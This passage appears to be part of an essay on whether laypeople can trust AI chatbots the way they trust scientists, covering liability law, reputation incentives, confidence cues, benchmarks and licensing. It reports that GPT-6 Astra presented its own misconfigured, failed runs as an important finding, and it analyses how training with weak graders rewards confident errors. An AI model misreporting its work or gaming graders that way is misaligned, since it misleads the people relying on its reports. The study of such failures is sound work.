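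In his second reply, *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), Peters considers how a human expert can justify a judgment when asked. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan can point to the plaques she saw, describe her training and cite her record. Software can provide something similar for an AI system by highlighting the parts of the scan that most influenced the system's output. Developers can then test this explanation by hiding those parts and checking whether the output changes. Peters accepts that no such method is foolproof, and suggests that responsibility and trust come in degrees.

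Peters is right that full understanding is too much to ask. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and nobody discovered how it works until the 1970s. Its makers could still answer for it, because they could find out what it did to patients.

A weaker version of Koskinen's third step still holds despite his criticism. Koskinen points out that scientists justify a claim with evidence that others can examine, however they first came to believe it. They can therefore answer for individual claims. A developer can usually answer only for a system's overall performance, such as a chatbot's score on medical questions.

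The weaker version applies better to the image classifiers that Koskinen discusses than to chatbots. There may be no evidence for a classifier's label on a scan except the label itself. A chatbot can cite the aspirin trials, and a heart specialist can check whether they support its advice without knowing anything about how the model works. But the man can expect some of the scientist's colleagues to look at the published work, whereas nobody else may ever see his conversation with the chatbot.

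Jakob Ortmann's reply, *Of Opaque Oracles*, challenges the first step instead. If established reliability is enough, as Ortmann thinks, scientists have to trust the people who tested an opaque system for the purpose at hand, but they don't have to trust anyone to understand it.

His counterexample is AlphaFold2, which predicts protein shapes. In 2020 the organisers of a regular contest gave it proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published, so its developers could not have fitted it to the answers. It scored about 92 out of 100 on the typical protein. People who could take responsibility ran the test, and they did not have to explain how AlphaFold2 reached its predictions.

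Scientists now rely on AlphaFold well beyond the proteins in such tests. Zakharova (2024) writes in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that they mostly take its predictions at face value, and that in drug discovery the experiments come much later. Ortmann's reply covers this practice only where the new proteins resemble the ones researchers have tested AlphaFold on. Scientists do object when they lose the chance to check. *Scientific slop*, an article on AI in genomics, describes how readily they adopted AlphaFold. Yet they protested when Google DeepMind restricted access to its successor, AlphaFold 3, and the company later released the code.

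Ortmann's condition is also more useful to the public. The man needs competent and honest people to have tested the chatbot on questions like his, but he doesn't need anyone to explain it to him.

### Who answers for AI in practice

Scientific journals have already decided who answers for text that AI produces. Early in 2023, after a few papers had listed ChatGPT as an author, *Nature* and *Science* ruled that AI systems could not be authors. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many medical journals follow, took the same position because chatbots cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. The human authors must answer for everything they submit, including text written by AI. In effect, the editors accept Koskinen's second step but reject her third, because they hold authors responsible for what an AI produced even if no one can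 explain how it did so.

The best-known court case about a chatbot's mistake involved Air Canada. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. But Air Canada did not allow applications after travel, a rule stated on another page of its website. Moffatt spent 1,630.36 Canadian dollars on flights, and the airline refused a refund.

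In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which decides small claims, interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the company was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

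A tribunal's decision on a small claim does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is directly relevant to Koskinen's argument. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for one particular false statement without anyone having to explain why the chatbot made it. The case was also easy because Air Canada set its own fare rules, so it could have known that the answer was wrong, and it was already doing business with the person who relied on it.

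Companies that offer general-purpose chatbots have sometimes fared better. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the American radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for the company. The journalist had quickly found that the claim was false, and Walters had suffered no measurable loss. The court also found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the claim as fact, partly because OpenAI warned that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Later that year, a court in Hamburg was stricter. In an interim order, it barred Elon Musk's company xAI from repeating a false statement by its chatbot Grok about how a campaign group was funded, and treated the statement as the company's own.

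The warnings are a problem for anyone who wants the public to defer to chatbots. If a warning frees the company from responsibility for its chatbot's answers, that is because the company has told people not to accept them without checking. A scientist who told the man to check every statement elsewhere would also give him a reason not to defer. Developers are inconsistent if they invite people to rely on a chatbot's medical advice and then argue in court that no reasonable person would rely on it.

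### The European Union's new liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) limits how much such warnings protect companies. It revises the rules on defective products, which let injured people claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It treats software as a product and AI developers as manufacturers. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes.

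The directive also eases the burden of proof when a product is opaque. Claimants normally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury. If technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove, they need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and the court will presume it unless the company rebuts it. The directive gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally. Companies can also lose if they withhold evidence that a court orders them to disclose.

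Someone harmed by a chatbot's advice might still be unable to claim compensation, because the directive covers software but not information. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old rules on the case of a woman who had a toxic reaction after following a newspaper column that mistakenly advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is like the newspaper column, and a claimant could argue that it is the output of faulty software. The directive doesn't settle which is right.

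Companies have another defence if they can show that even the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. The opacity behind Koskinen's problem is not enough to establish this defence, because a defect that nobody can explain may still be discoverable. If testers could have found that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about aspirin, the defence should fail, even if nobody can see everything the model has learned.

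The rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to write them into national law. Many are likely to be late. The law firm Reed Smith, in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), counted only three that had finished by late summer: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. The rules will also vary somewhat by country; Finland, for example, will not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect.

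The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss, so Moffatt would have got nothing under it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and notes that the directive would not make a company repay lost money.

The European Commission proposed separate rules on liability for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act. The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but it doesn't give an injured person a claim for compensation.

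EU rules also require some accountability inside AI companies. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how developers that follow the code should decide who manages, oversees and independently checks the most serious risks from their models. That may give regulators someone to question about a possible disaster, but it does not give the man anyone to question about his aspirin.

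### Can a developer's liability take the place of a scientist's answerability?

Developers can therefore be held accountable for AI. In some ways their liability would protect the man better than a scientist's accountability does. A finding of misconduct punishes the scientist but doesn't compensate people who followed the bad advice, while a successful claim against a developer would compensate the man. Under the directive, he would not have to show that anyone had been dishonest or careless.

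Liability is less effective at correcting mistakes. When a journal retracts a paper, it attaches a public notice that later readers can find. A developer can update its chatbot, but people who already received the wrong answer may never hear about the correction. A court case can also end in a private settlement that keeps outsiders from learning what went wrong.

Liability also works only when a claimant can link an injury to the advice, which is often impossible in medicine. Suppose that for men like this one, ten years of aspirin raises the chance of a serious bleed from 2 in 100 to 3 in 100 and lowers the chance of a heart attack from 10 in 100 to 9 in 100. If the chatbot wrongly tells such men to take aspirin, two of every three who bleed would have bled anyway. If it wrongly tells them not to, nine of every ten who have heart attacks would have had them anyway. Men in either group would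 struggle to show that the advice probably caused their injury, even though both mistakes do harm.

On these invented figures, each mistake harms one man in 100, but a man who bleeds after being advised to take aspirin has a much stronger legal claim than one who has a heart attack after being advised against it. A developer that cared mainly about lawsuits would therefore train its chatbot to advise against aspirin whenever there was doubt, including for some men whom aspirin would help. Doctors who fear being sued are under similar pressure. The scientist, however, would have to defend a mistake in either direction to colleagues who know the trials.

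## Reputation and the cost of being wrong

A scientist who misleads people risks losing the respect of colleagues as well as facing formal penalties. Colleagues may stop citing the scientist's work, turn down joint projects and double-check whatever the scientist tells them. Carelessness well short of misconduct can also lead to this. A man who asks the scientist about aspirin may never have met these colleagues, but their opinion protects him because it gives the scientist a reason not to tell him more than the evidence supports.

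*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber et al., 2010) argues that the main danger in believing other people lies in their interests and honesty rather than their competence. Speakers' interests rarely match the listener's exactly, and speakers sometimes do best by deceiving him. *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (Sperber, 2013), a later defence of this view, argues that speakers are honest largely because listeners are watchful. If that is right, a layperson who could never catch a false claim still benefits when other people could catch it.

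A source's word is also better evidence when the source has something to lose by being wrong. A claim is evidence only if the source would have been less likely to make it if it were false. Someone with nothing at stake might recommend aspirin whether or not it works.

### When honesty pays

Whether reputation keeps a source honest depends heavily on detection. Suppose a source gains *g* now by misstating something, perhaps in attention or in time saved by not checking. Others detect the misstatement with probability *d*, and the source then loses future standing worth *V*. The average loss from misstating is *dV*, so the source does better by being honest when *dV* is greater than *g*.

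Suppose that for a scientist *g* is 1, *d* is 0.05 and *V* is 40. The average loss from a misstatement is 0.05 × 40 = 2, against a gain of 1. The scientist does better to be honest, even though 19 misstatements in 20 escape notice, because a long career is at stake. If *V* fell to 15 as the scientist neared retirement, the average loss would be only 0.75, and honesty would no longer be the better choice. The model leaves out conscience, which keeps many people honest when nobody is watching. It covers only misstatements the source could have avoided by being candid or by checking.

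A chatbot has no career to lose, so its *V* is zero, and *dV* is zero even if people detect every error.

Besides any legal liability, the developer has a reputation to lose, but that reputation depends on the chatbot's average record. Suppose the chatbot answers a million medical questions a day and gets 3 in 100 wrong. One more mistake raises the daily total from 30,000 to 30,001, which no customer could notice. Customers might well leave if the total doubled. The developer therefore has good reason to keep the error rate down, but almost none to take special care over this man's question. A single answer occasionally makes the news, as the Air Canada chatbot's did, but bad advice to one person about aspirin rarely will.

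A chatbot that gets 3 in 100 answers wrong might still be more accurate than a scientist, and then a person would do well to rely on it. But they would have no way to tell which answers were wrong. With a scientist, one clue is how sure the scientist sounds.

### Confidence as a commitment

A scientist who says "I'm certain" has more to lose by being wrong than one who says "probably". In *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017) tested whether listeners penalize confident advisers more for their mistakes. Participants received the same advice from two people, one confident and one not, and more often followed the confident one. When the advice turned out to be wrong, they came to trust the hesitant adviser more than the confident one.

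In other experiments, participants followed an adviser either because the adviser sounded confident or because the adviser seemed competent. When the advice failed, they lost more trust in advisers they had followed for their confidence. Listeners apparently treat confidence as a kind of guarantee and penalise people who give it wrongly, so speakers have a reason to sound only as sure as they are.

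Users can penalise a chatbot too, by trusting it less or switching to another, but this has no effect on the model, and losing one user hardly affects the developer. Confidence is a useful cue among people because they are penalised for being confidently wrong, and that reason doesn't apply to a chatbot.

Readers still respond to a model's confident wording. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on about 65 per cent of the answers that contained expressions of certainty. The paper combined this rate with how often each model sounded certain while wrong, and estimated a risk of nearly 10 per cent that a person would rely on a confidently worded wrong answer from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Developers have since replaced GPT-4o with better models, but readers' tendency to rely on confident answers may not have changed as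 much.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that people generally overestimated how accurate the models' answers were, which they call the calibration gap. They also found a discrimination gap, a difference between how well models and people could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a finding that longer explanations made users more confident in AI answers without helping them pick out the wrong ones.

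According to a UC Irvine (2025) account of the research, Steyvers thinks developers can train models to convey their uncertainty in their explanations. Confident wording would then be informative again, although the chatbot would still have nothing at stake. A user would have to trust that the developer had trained the model well.

### Whether users find out

Reputation also depends on *d*, the chance that someone notices. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. In one experiment, students answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and some then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot. For the first four, the chatbot argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. For the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student was very sure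 of. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table gives the share of students whom the chatbot talked out of their correct answer to the fifth question.

| | Chatbot right four times | Chatbot wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not | 38% | 48% |

When students got feedback, the chatbot lost most of its influence if it had a bad record. A bad record had no clear effect on students who got no feedback, since the difference between 38 and 48 per cent could easily be chance. The man is like the students without feedback, because his own health won't show whether the advice was right.

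Another of the experiments compared AI with human advisers and this time gave every participant feedback. An AI that had been right four times out of four won people over on the last question 90 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for one that had been right only twice. For human advisers the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, a difference too small to show a real effect. People can therefore judge an AI by its record at least as strictly as they judge a person, if someone tells them what the record is. However, the human advisers were ordinary participants defending positions that the researchers had assigned, so the comparison is only weak evidence about scientists.

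Participants were much worse at working out why an adviser was wrong. On a seven-point scale, those who had met the consistently wrong chatbot in the first experiment rated honest error at 5.7 and deliberate deception at 5.9. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to mislead participants. Sperber and colleagues argue that dishonesty is the main danger, and these participants could not recognise it even when they knew the answers were wrong.

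Users seldom tell a chatbot that it has failed. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a language model to label 100,000 real ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model labelled 63 per cent of them as containing some kind of failure. In 79 per cent of those failures the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, in 12 per cent the failure was visible, and the rest were mixed. Some of the silent users may have noticed the failure and left. Most conversations contained only one user message, and in longer ones the silent share fell to 50 per cent. Newer models failed much less often on a sample of the same requests, but the labelling model still classified most of their failures as invisible.

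Users may also check less when they have an AI to ask. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people with access to AI checked facts significantly less while answering medical questions, and did worse.

### Where an AI's reputation attaches

A scientist's reputation belongs to one person, whose abilities usually change slowly. When a chatbot gives a bad answer, people might blame the version they used, all of the company's models, or AI in general.

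People seem to carry some of their trust in an AI system from one use to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. Its accuracy differed between tasks. People who ended one task believing it to be 10 percentage points more accurate began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within each task, participants revised their estimates only about half as much as the evidence warranted. People who see a chatbot correct their spelling well may therefore trust its medical advice somewhat more than they have reason to.

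An AI can lose credibility it deserves. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) proposes that when an AI fails at a task humans find easy, people treat the failure as strong evidence about its overall ability. This is a sensible way to judge people, since a doctor who couldn't add would be alarming. But a chatbot can fail at something simple and still give good advice about aspirin.

An AI model's track record becomes harder to use when a new version replaces it. Jones and colleagues had to use GPT-5 in their last experiment because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, the model they used in their first ones. A new version is usually better on average, but it may fail on different questions. Suppose the old version got 30 of 1,000 test questions wrong, and the new one gets 20 wrong because it fixes 25 of the old mistakes but makes 15 new ones. Users who had learned where the old version went wrong would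 now distrust the new version on questions it gets right and trust it on some it gets wrong.

A developer keeps its company name from one AI model version to the next, so it retains some incentive to avoid errors. But it can retire a version that has embarrassed it and give the next one a new name, while a disgraced scientist keeps the same identity.

### One failure, many suspects

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found that people generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. Its 13 studies, run before ChatGPT existed, had 3,724 participants in all. In one, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly home care had fallen from 56 hours to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely another algorithm, or another person,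 was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was about the same in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology.

Participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another than they rated people doing the same job, and the researchers found that this perceived similarity accounted for most of the gap. Telling participants that the algorithms had little in common removed the gap.

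Later tests mostly agree, though not about the cause. In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in which people generalised more broadly from AI errors than from human errors. They attribute this to people seeing AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes. In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) found that when people used several algorithms, poor performance by one made them less willing to use unrelated ones.

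*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) studied wrongdoing rather than error. Participants read about an assistant, either a chatbot or a person, who deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind at work. The bad impression spread to other assistants of the same kind about equally in both cases. In a second experiment, participants judged AIs or humans "in general". Their rating of how likely AIs were to act badly rose from 2.51 to 3.61 on a seven-point scale, while the rating for humans barely changed. That comparison is uneven because everyone already knows a great deal about humans in general. The equal result for assistants better indicates whether people would treat two professions differently, and it suggests that the double standard is narrower than the paper's title implies.

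If blame spreads across the industry, each developer has less reason to be careful. Suppose the scientist's figures apply again, so a misstatement gains the developer 1 and has a 5% chance of being detected. If detection reduces public trust by 40 and five developers share that loss equally, the one at fault loses 8. Its average loss per misstatement is 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, less than the gain of 1. In reality the developer at fault probably bears more than an equal share, since customers can see whose chatbot it was.

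### Training in place of reputation

Perhaps a chatbot doesn't need a reputation to lose. During training, developers score a model's answers and adjust the model to make the kinds of answer that scored badly less likely. This penalises errors directly, before anyone has relied on them. Unlike a scientist's concern for reputation, it doesn't depend on ambition or weaken as retirement approaches.

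Penalties in training can discourage an AI from giving wrong answers where trainers can recognise them, but these penalties depend on detection, just as reputation does. Suppose graders give a confident answer one point more than an admission of uncertainty, and deduct five points if they spot that the answer is wrong. Training will discourage confident mistakes only if graders catch more than one in five. If they catch one in ten, the average deduction is half a point, which is less than the one point gained for confidence, so training will make confident mistakes more common.

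Graders can catch nearly all errors in arithmetic, because they have the correct answers, and many errors in computer code, because they can run it. Doctors can supply answers to common medical questions, such as whether a healthy 58-year-old should start taking aspirin, since expert panels have published advice on it. An answer about aspirin for someone with an unusual combination of illnesses is much harder to grade.

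Users' complaints can't fill the gap if, as Potts and Sudhof found, only about one failure in eight is plainly visible. Graders can't fill it either if they are unsure of the answer themselves. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the last question was one the student had felt unsure about, and the chatbot was no less persuasive when it argued for the false answer. Graders who are as easily persuaded would reward convincing mistakes along with correct answers, and the man would probably believe those mistakes too.

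## Credentials, test scores and what they show

The scientist whom the man asked about aspirin has a doctorate, while the chatbot has test scores published by its developer, which may well include near-perfect results on questions from medical licensing exams. Goldman counts credentials among the cues that laypeople can use to choose between experts. The chatbot's scores are weaker evidence than a degree, because people earn credentials by doing much more than passing an exam, and an exam predicts a person's other abilities for reasons that may not apply to a model.

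### What a doctorate or licence certifies

Doctoral students spend several years doing research under a supervisor, who sees their failed experiments as well as their published results. They then defend a thesis before examiners who can fail it and who know the subject well enough to ask about what it leaves out.

A medical licence involves even more supervision. Future doctors in the United States must pass a three-part national exam and work under senior doctors for at least a year before they can practise alone, and most spend three years or more under supervision. Their supervisors learn things that a written exam can't measure, such as whether a new doctor notices when a patient is leaving something out, and whether they call for help in time.

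People can also lose a medical licence or a doctorate. State medical boards suspend or withdraw the licences of doctors who turn out to be incompetent or dishonest. Universities seldom take back a doctorate, but in 2004 the University of Konstanz revoked the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön's because he had invented data in a later job. It had found no fraud in his thesis.

A chatbot can finish the written medical exam in minutes, but developers seldom put it through anything like the rest of a doctor's training. They can, however, test a model on more cases in a day than a trainee sees in years. That could make up for the lack of supervised practice, provided the test cases resemble the questions people ask and the way they ask them.

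### Why an exam predicts what a person can do

A medical exam covers only a small part of a doctor's work, but it is informative about the rest because people who are good at one subject tend to be good at others, as the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 when he compared schoolchildren's marks. Nobody can memorise the answers to every possible question, so candidates who do well on a few hundred questions have usually learned the subject. They learned it through years of lectures and hospital work, which taught them other things too. Examiners also needn't test abilities that all candidates have, such as remembering what a patient said ten minutes ago.

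Psychologists measure how closely two abilities go together with a correlation, which is 0 if there is no such link and 1 if one ability predicts the other perfectly. They measure each person's score in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the group's scores spread around the average. The best simple prediction is then:

expected job performance = correlation × test score

Suppose test scores and job performance correlate at 0.5. Someone who scores two standard deviations above average on the test, roughly the top 2 per cent, should on average be 0.5 × 2 = 1 standard deviation above average on the job, or in about the top 16 per cent. The prediction is closer to the average because a very high score usually comes partly from luck, or from skills that matter only in exams.

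Individuals still vary a lot around the prediction. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the error is √(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.87. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about one in eight of these excellent test-takers will do the job worse than average, compared with half of people chosen at random.

A correlation of 0.5 may be too high. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between general ability tests and job performance at 0.51, but Paul Sackett and colleagues revised it to 0.31 in 2022. At the lower figure, the same person should perform only about 0.6 standard deviations above average on the job. Employers and licensing bodies have good reason to look at more than a test score even when all the candidates are human.

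### Why the prediction lapses for a model

Researchers arrive at a correlation such as 0.5 by testing a group of people and then measuring how well they do their jobs. The correlation allows predictions about other people from the same population, but it doesn't automatically apply to anything else that can answer the questions. Among adults, for example, height predicts weight fairly well, but that relationship isn't a way to estimate the weight of a ladder.

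A language model is outside the population in the same way, so the formula gives no prediction for it. The model could be much worse or much better at the job than a person with the same score. Two of the reasons exams work for people are also weaker for models. A model can do very well on an exam without the experience a human candidate would need, because it can take in more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, including textbooks and practice questions. It may also lack an ability that examiners never test because every human candidate has it.

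Developers can make test scores less informative by preparing models for particular tests. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) compare this to coaching a student for the SAT, a US college entrance test. They add that test designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, though much real work is hard to grade.

An obvious remedy is to treat models as a population of their own and measure how strongly their abilities correlate. They correlate to some extent, which is why Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, can combine many tests into one Capabilities Index. But the correlation is imperfect. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, two points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but was three points behind it on software engineering alone.

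A model's score on one test partly predicts its scores on others, but predicting how well it will do real work requires a separate measurement. Researchers may have to repeat that measurement as developers change how they build and train models.

### From medical tests to medical conversations

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents one of the best results so far on a medical test, and the result also appeared in *Science*. Its system, MAI-DxO, runs several AI agents that play a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and argue about the diagnosis. This is much more demanding than an exam, where the question already contains all the relevant facts.

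The main test used 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. 박 (2026) reports the results in the Korean news article *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of the cases. Generalist doctors correctly diagnosed 36 per cent with textbooks and internet searches, and 22 per cent without them. On a separate set of emergency admissions, the system scored 80 per cent and the doctors 47 per cent.

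The doctors worked alone, whereas hospitals usually give such difficult cases to specialists or teams, as Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian report. Сизов also notes that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, with the best results on OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The score therefore applies to the particular combination of software tested, and Microsoft could not assume it would stay the same with a different model.

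The test also did not show whether using the system would make patients healthier, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

An Oxford-led trial tested what happens when people with no medical training ask AI models for medical help. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios to imagine themselves in, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name possible causes and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three AI models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

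The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model read the whole scenario and named one | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

People who used the models were less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds were 1.76 times as high. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

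The models performed worse in conversation partly because people didn't tell them enough. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the first message left out important information in 16. Only seven of those 16 users mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

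Participants also struggled to pick out the right suggestions. The models' responses included about two conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. Of the conditions participants listed afterwards, 39 per cent were correct, so their own judgement added very little.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether exam scores could have predicted how well people did when using the models. They gave each model licensing-exam questions on the same topics as the scenarios, which produced 30 pairs of results. In 26 of the 30, the model scored higher on the exam questions than people did when using it. More importantly, the exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did. The sample is small, but the result is discouraging for the proposal to measure correlations among models.

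The researchers then replaced the participants with AI programs that played patients. The models did better with these simulated patients than with real people, and the simulated results only weakly matched the human ones. That is a reason for caution about Microsoft's result, which also depends on a simulated patient.

The three models in the trial date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable. A system that asks good questions, as MAI-DxO should, might avoid many of the failures in which users left something out. The participants were also acting, and someone with a real headache might describe it better. But more medical knowledge alone can't close the whole gap, because the older models already named a relevant condition nearly every time when they had all the facts.

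The man with the aspirin could have the same problem. An exam question about aspirin would mention a past stomach ulcer if it mattered. In conversation, he has to realise that it matters and mention it, or the chatbot has to ask. A doctor learns to ask during supervised practice, which a model's exam score doesn't measure.

### From test scores to ordinary work

Epoch AI has compared models' test scores with their performance at work by giving them tasks from its own staff's jobs. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the standard they expect of one another, so a score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

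The highest-scoring models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, averaged 65 per cent. Hong and colleagues explain that Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it, so the score does not mean that AI could do two-thirds of the work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

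Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the standard for employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index. A top score on the index therefore did not guarantee that a model could do Epoch's own work well enough.

Epoch is one small organisation grading a kind of work it knows well, and many human drafts need revision too. Still, its results fit the experience of Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that the model is often as good as a human expert but still falls well behind in important parts of many tasks. Mollick adds that these gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. They are presumably also harder for a layperson to notice.

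Trying a model on the actual job can justify relying on it. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. They could do this because they can tell whether a chart is good, but the man can't judge medical advice that way.

### Licensing and auditing AI

Governments have begun to decide whether an AI system can have anything like a licence. California already prohibited people from falsely using titles such as "M.D.", and its law AB 489, in force since January 2026, extends the prohibition to companies that develop or deploy AI. Neither their advertising nor the AI system itself may use terms that imply that a licensed person is giving the advice. The boards that license health professionals enforce the law, and each use of a prohibited term counts as a separate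 violation.

The law keeps medical titles useful as a sign of expertise, since "M.D." would soon mean little if any chatbot could use it. But the law does not require a chatbot's advice to be good, so one that openly describes itself as AI can still give bad advice about aspirin in the manner of an experienced doctor.

Utah has gone further and let an AI system do part of a doctor's job. In January 2026 the state announced a trial in which a system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The trial covers about 190 common medicines and excludes some riskier ones, such as painkillers. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system may issue renewals in that class on its own.

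This is much closer to supervised practice than an exam is, and it is perhaps the nearest thing so far to the certification that Ross hoped could support trust in opaque AI. But the permission is narrow, because a doctor has already decided that the patient should take the medicine, whereas the man is asking whether to start one.

A review of 250 cases can also miss uncommon mistakes. If a system makes a dangerous error in 1.2 per cent of renewals, the chance of seeing none in 250 is 0.988²⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent. A system with a perfect result could therefore still make around 12 dangerous errors in every 1,000 renewals. More reviews would reduce the uncertainty, but the earlier ones might no longer apply after a substantial change to the model. A newly licensed doctor may also make rare mistakes that no supervisor saw, but one doctor treats far fewer people than a statewide system could.

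With SB 315, signed into law in July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large developers of the most advanced models. The audits will take place every year from 2028. They should give outsiders some evidence of whether developers manage severe risks responsibly, which outsiders now learn about mostly from the developers themselves. But a company can manage these risks responsibly and still have a chatbot that gives poor advice on aspirin.

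### When a computer can check the answer

People don't need a source's credentials when they can check its answer. Mathematicians have taken this kind of checking furthest, with programs that can verify a proof no matter who or what wrote it.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the largest example. Mathematicians use groups to describe symmetry, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the building blocks of finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Most other mathematicians have had to trust it, much as Hardwig describes members of a research team relying on one another's results.

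Engineers and mathematicians at Axiom directed dozens of AI agents that translated the proof into about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions and proofs precisely enough that a computer can check every step. Its kernel, the core program that does the checking, verified the whole proof, as Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow, regardless of how the agents found it or how often they had been wrong before.

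The work also exposed errors that human experts had missed, even though the people who wrote the original articles had excellent credentials. Axiom lists 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, besides many misprints and other minor slips. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where the team found a problem in a published argument and had to use a different one.

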